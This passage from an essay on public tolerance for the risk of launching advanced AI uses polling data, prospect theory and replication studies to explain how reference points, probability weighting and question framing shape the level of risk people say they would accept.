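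The baseline effect therefore shows up most clearly when people's own lives or bodies are at stake, as they would be in an AI launch. That is encouraging for the hypothesis, but the effect is modest enough that other motives, such as party loyalty, can hide it. In the *Politico* poll, 40% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 wanted companies to continue building advanced AI, compared with 28% of Kamala Harris's voters. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats approved of the president's performance, and 18% of Republicans put innovation first, compared with 10% of Democrats. The people happier with the government were thus more willing to press on with AI, the opposite of what the baseline effect would predict.

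The parties also disagree about the danger. YouGov found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious. But in late 2024, when a Democrat was president, Democrats had been more confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest, by 56% to 45%, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). The questions differ, but the answers seem to reflect trust in whoever governs more than a settled view of how good life is.

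### When the present feels like a loss

A person's opinion of the present can affect their choices without changing how much they expect to gain. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is usually what they have or expect to have. People tend to avoid risk when choosing between likely gains and to seek it when choosing between likely losses. The original evidence came from hypothetical choices about money.

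| Situation | Safe option | Gamble | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | Win 3,000 | 80% chance of winning 4,000 | 20% |
| Losses | Lose 3,000 | 80% chance of losing 4,000 | 92% |
| Given 1,000 first | Win 500 more | 50% chance of winning 1,000 more | 16% |
| Given 2,000 first | Lose 500 | 50% chance of losing 1,000 | 69% |

In both of the last two choices, the safe option leaves a person with 1,500 and the gamble leaves them with either 1,000 or 2,000. Changing only the starting point moved most people from the safe option to the gamble.

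Tversky and Kahneman later found the same pattern with lives. They asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. Given a choice between saving 200 for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When that option was described as 400 people dying, only 22% chose it.

Both sets of results have held up well. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 study in 2020 with 4,098 people in 19 countries, and 94% of the items replicated, though the effects were often smaller. Richard Klein and colleagues replicated the disease problem across 36 samples in 2014, with an effect roughly half the original size. The pattern is weaker still with real money. Susan Laury and Charles Holt found in 2008 that more than half of the people who avoided risk over hypothetical gains sought it over hypothetical losses, but with cash the most common pattern was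 to avoid risk in both cases. The switch was even rarer with larger amounts, which is a reason to doubt that it would be strong when everything is at stake.

The theory implies that the break-even AI risk depends on what a person regards as normal. The next table sets the baseline at 1, success at 2 and extinction at 0, so the break-even risk under expected utility is 50%. It uses Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, in which losses count 2.25 times as much as equal gains and the value of each is proportional to its size raised to the power 0.88.

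| What the person regards as normal | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| Not being alive, so that any life is a gain | 46% |
| The present | 31% |
| A world halfway between the present and success | 47% |
| Success | 54% |

Someone who sees the present as normal is the most cautious, because they see the gamble as an equal gain and loss, and the loss hurts more. Someone who thinks people should already be free of disease and poverty experiences the present as a loss and accepts a 54% risk of catastrophe, even though both agree on how good each outcome would be. Political anger or a recent bereavement could therefore make a person more willing to gamble without making them expect more from success.

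Disappointment does not always lead people to take more risks. After the 2011 floods in Brisbane, Lionel Page and colleagues offered homeowners on either side of the flood line a choice between $10 and a scratch card with a small chance of winning $500,000. Flood victims were 50% more likely to take the card. In Indonesia, however, Lisa Cameron and Manisha Shah found in 2015 that people who had recently lived through a flood or earthquake took fewer risks, apparently because they now expected more disasters. A bad experience can lower people's reference point over time or make further danger seem more likely, and either could cancel the urge to win back what they lost.

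People choose differently when probabilities are small. In the 1979 study, 72% of people preferred a one-in-1,000 chance of winning 5,000 to a certain gain of 5, but 83% preferred a certain loss of 5 to a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people give very unlikely outcomes too much weight. Their 1992 estimates imply that people weigh a 2% chance of a loss as if it were about 6%, and a 10% chance as if it were about 17%. Even a person who resents the present might therefore refuse a launch at Aaronson's 2% risk if success would improve on the present only slightly.

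### What the answers leave out

People accept large risks more easily when the question is hypothetical. In 2002 Holt and Laury offered people the same choices between safer and riskier lotteries at several payment levels. People became much more cautious as real payments rose by factors of 20, 50 and 90, but raising imaginary payments made little difference. Nobody can repeat this test with a real risk of extinction. If the pattern carries over, people who accept a 10% risk in an online vote would accept less when their answer had real consequences.

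The risk people say they would accept may also depend on how the stakes are described. In 2019, Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked people to compare a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought losing the last 20% was worse than losing the first 80%. When told that the survivors would build a utopia, about three quarters did. People may therefore accept a higher risk when a question mentions only the deaths than when it also mentions the future humanity would lose.

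Many people can't express small risks reliably even when they have a view. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2% when people gave a percentage. When the researchers supplied examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "one in X", the median fell to about one in 30 million. A change of format might move answers about acceptable risk just as far, so a survey that reported an average tolerance of 2% would mean little unless both formats gave similar results.

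Disagreement about the odds can also look like disagreement about values. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people who came to hear Soares speak at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range in about an hour. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median of 5% in response to nearly the same question. The audience had chosen to attend and may have felt some pressure to agree, so the results are weak evidence of what the public thinks.

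They do illustrate how far opinion could move while values stayed the same. Suppose a woman would accept a 60% risk for the future she hopes for. She arrives thinking the risk is 50% and supports a launch, then leaves thinking it is 70% and opposes one. A pollster who asked only whether she favoured a pause would record a change of mind, and might wrongly conclude that she had come to value the present world more. The pollster could distinguish a change in her risk estimate from a change in her values by asking her to assume a fixed risk and, separately, to rate her life and the promised future, provided that she answered using the stated risk rather than her own estimate.
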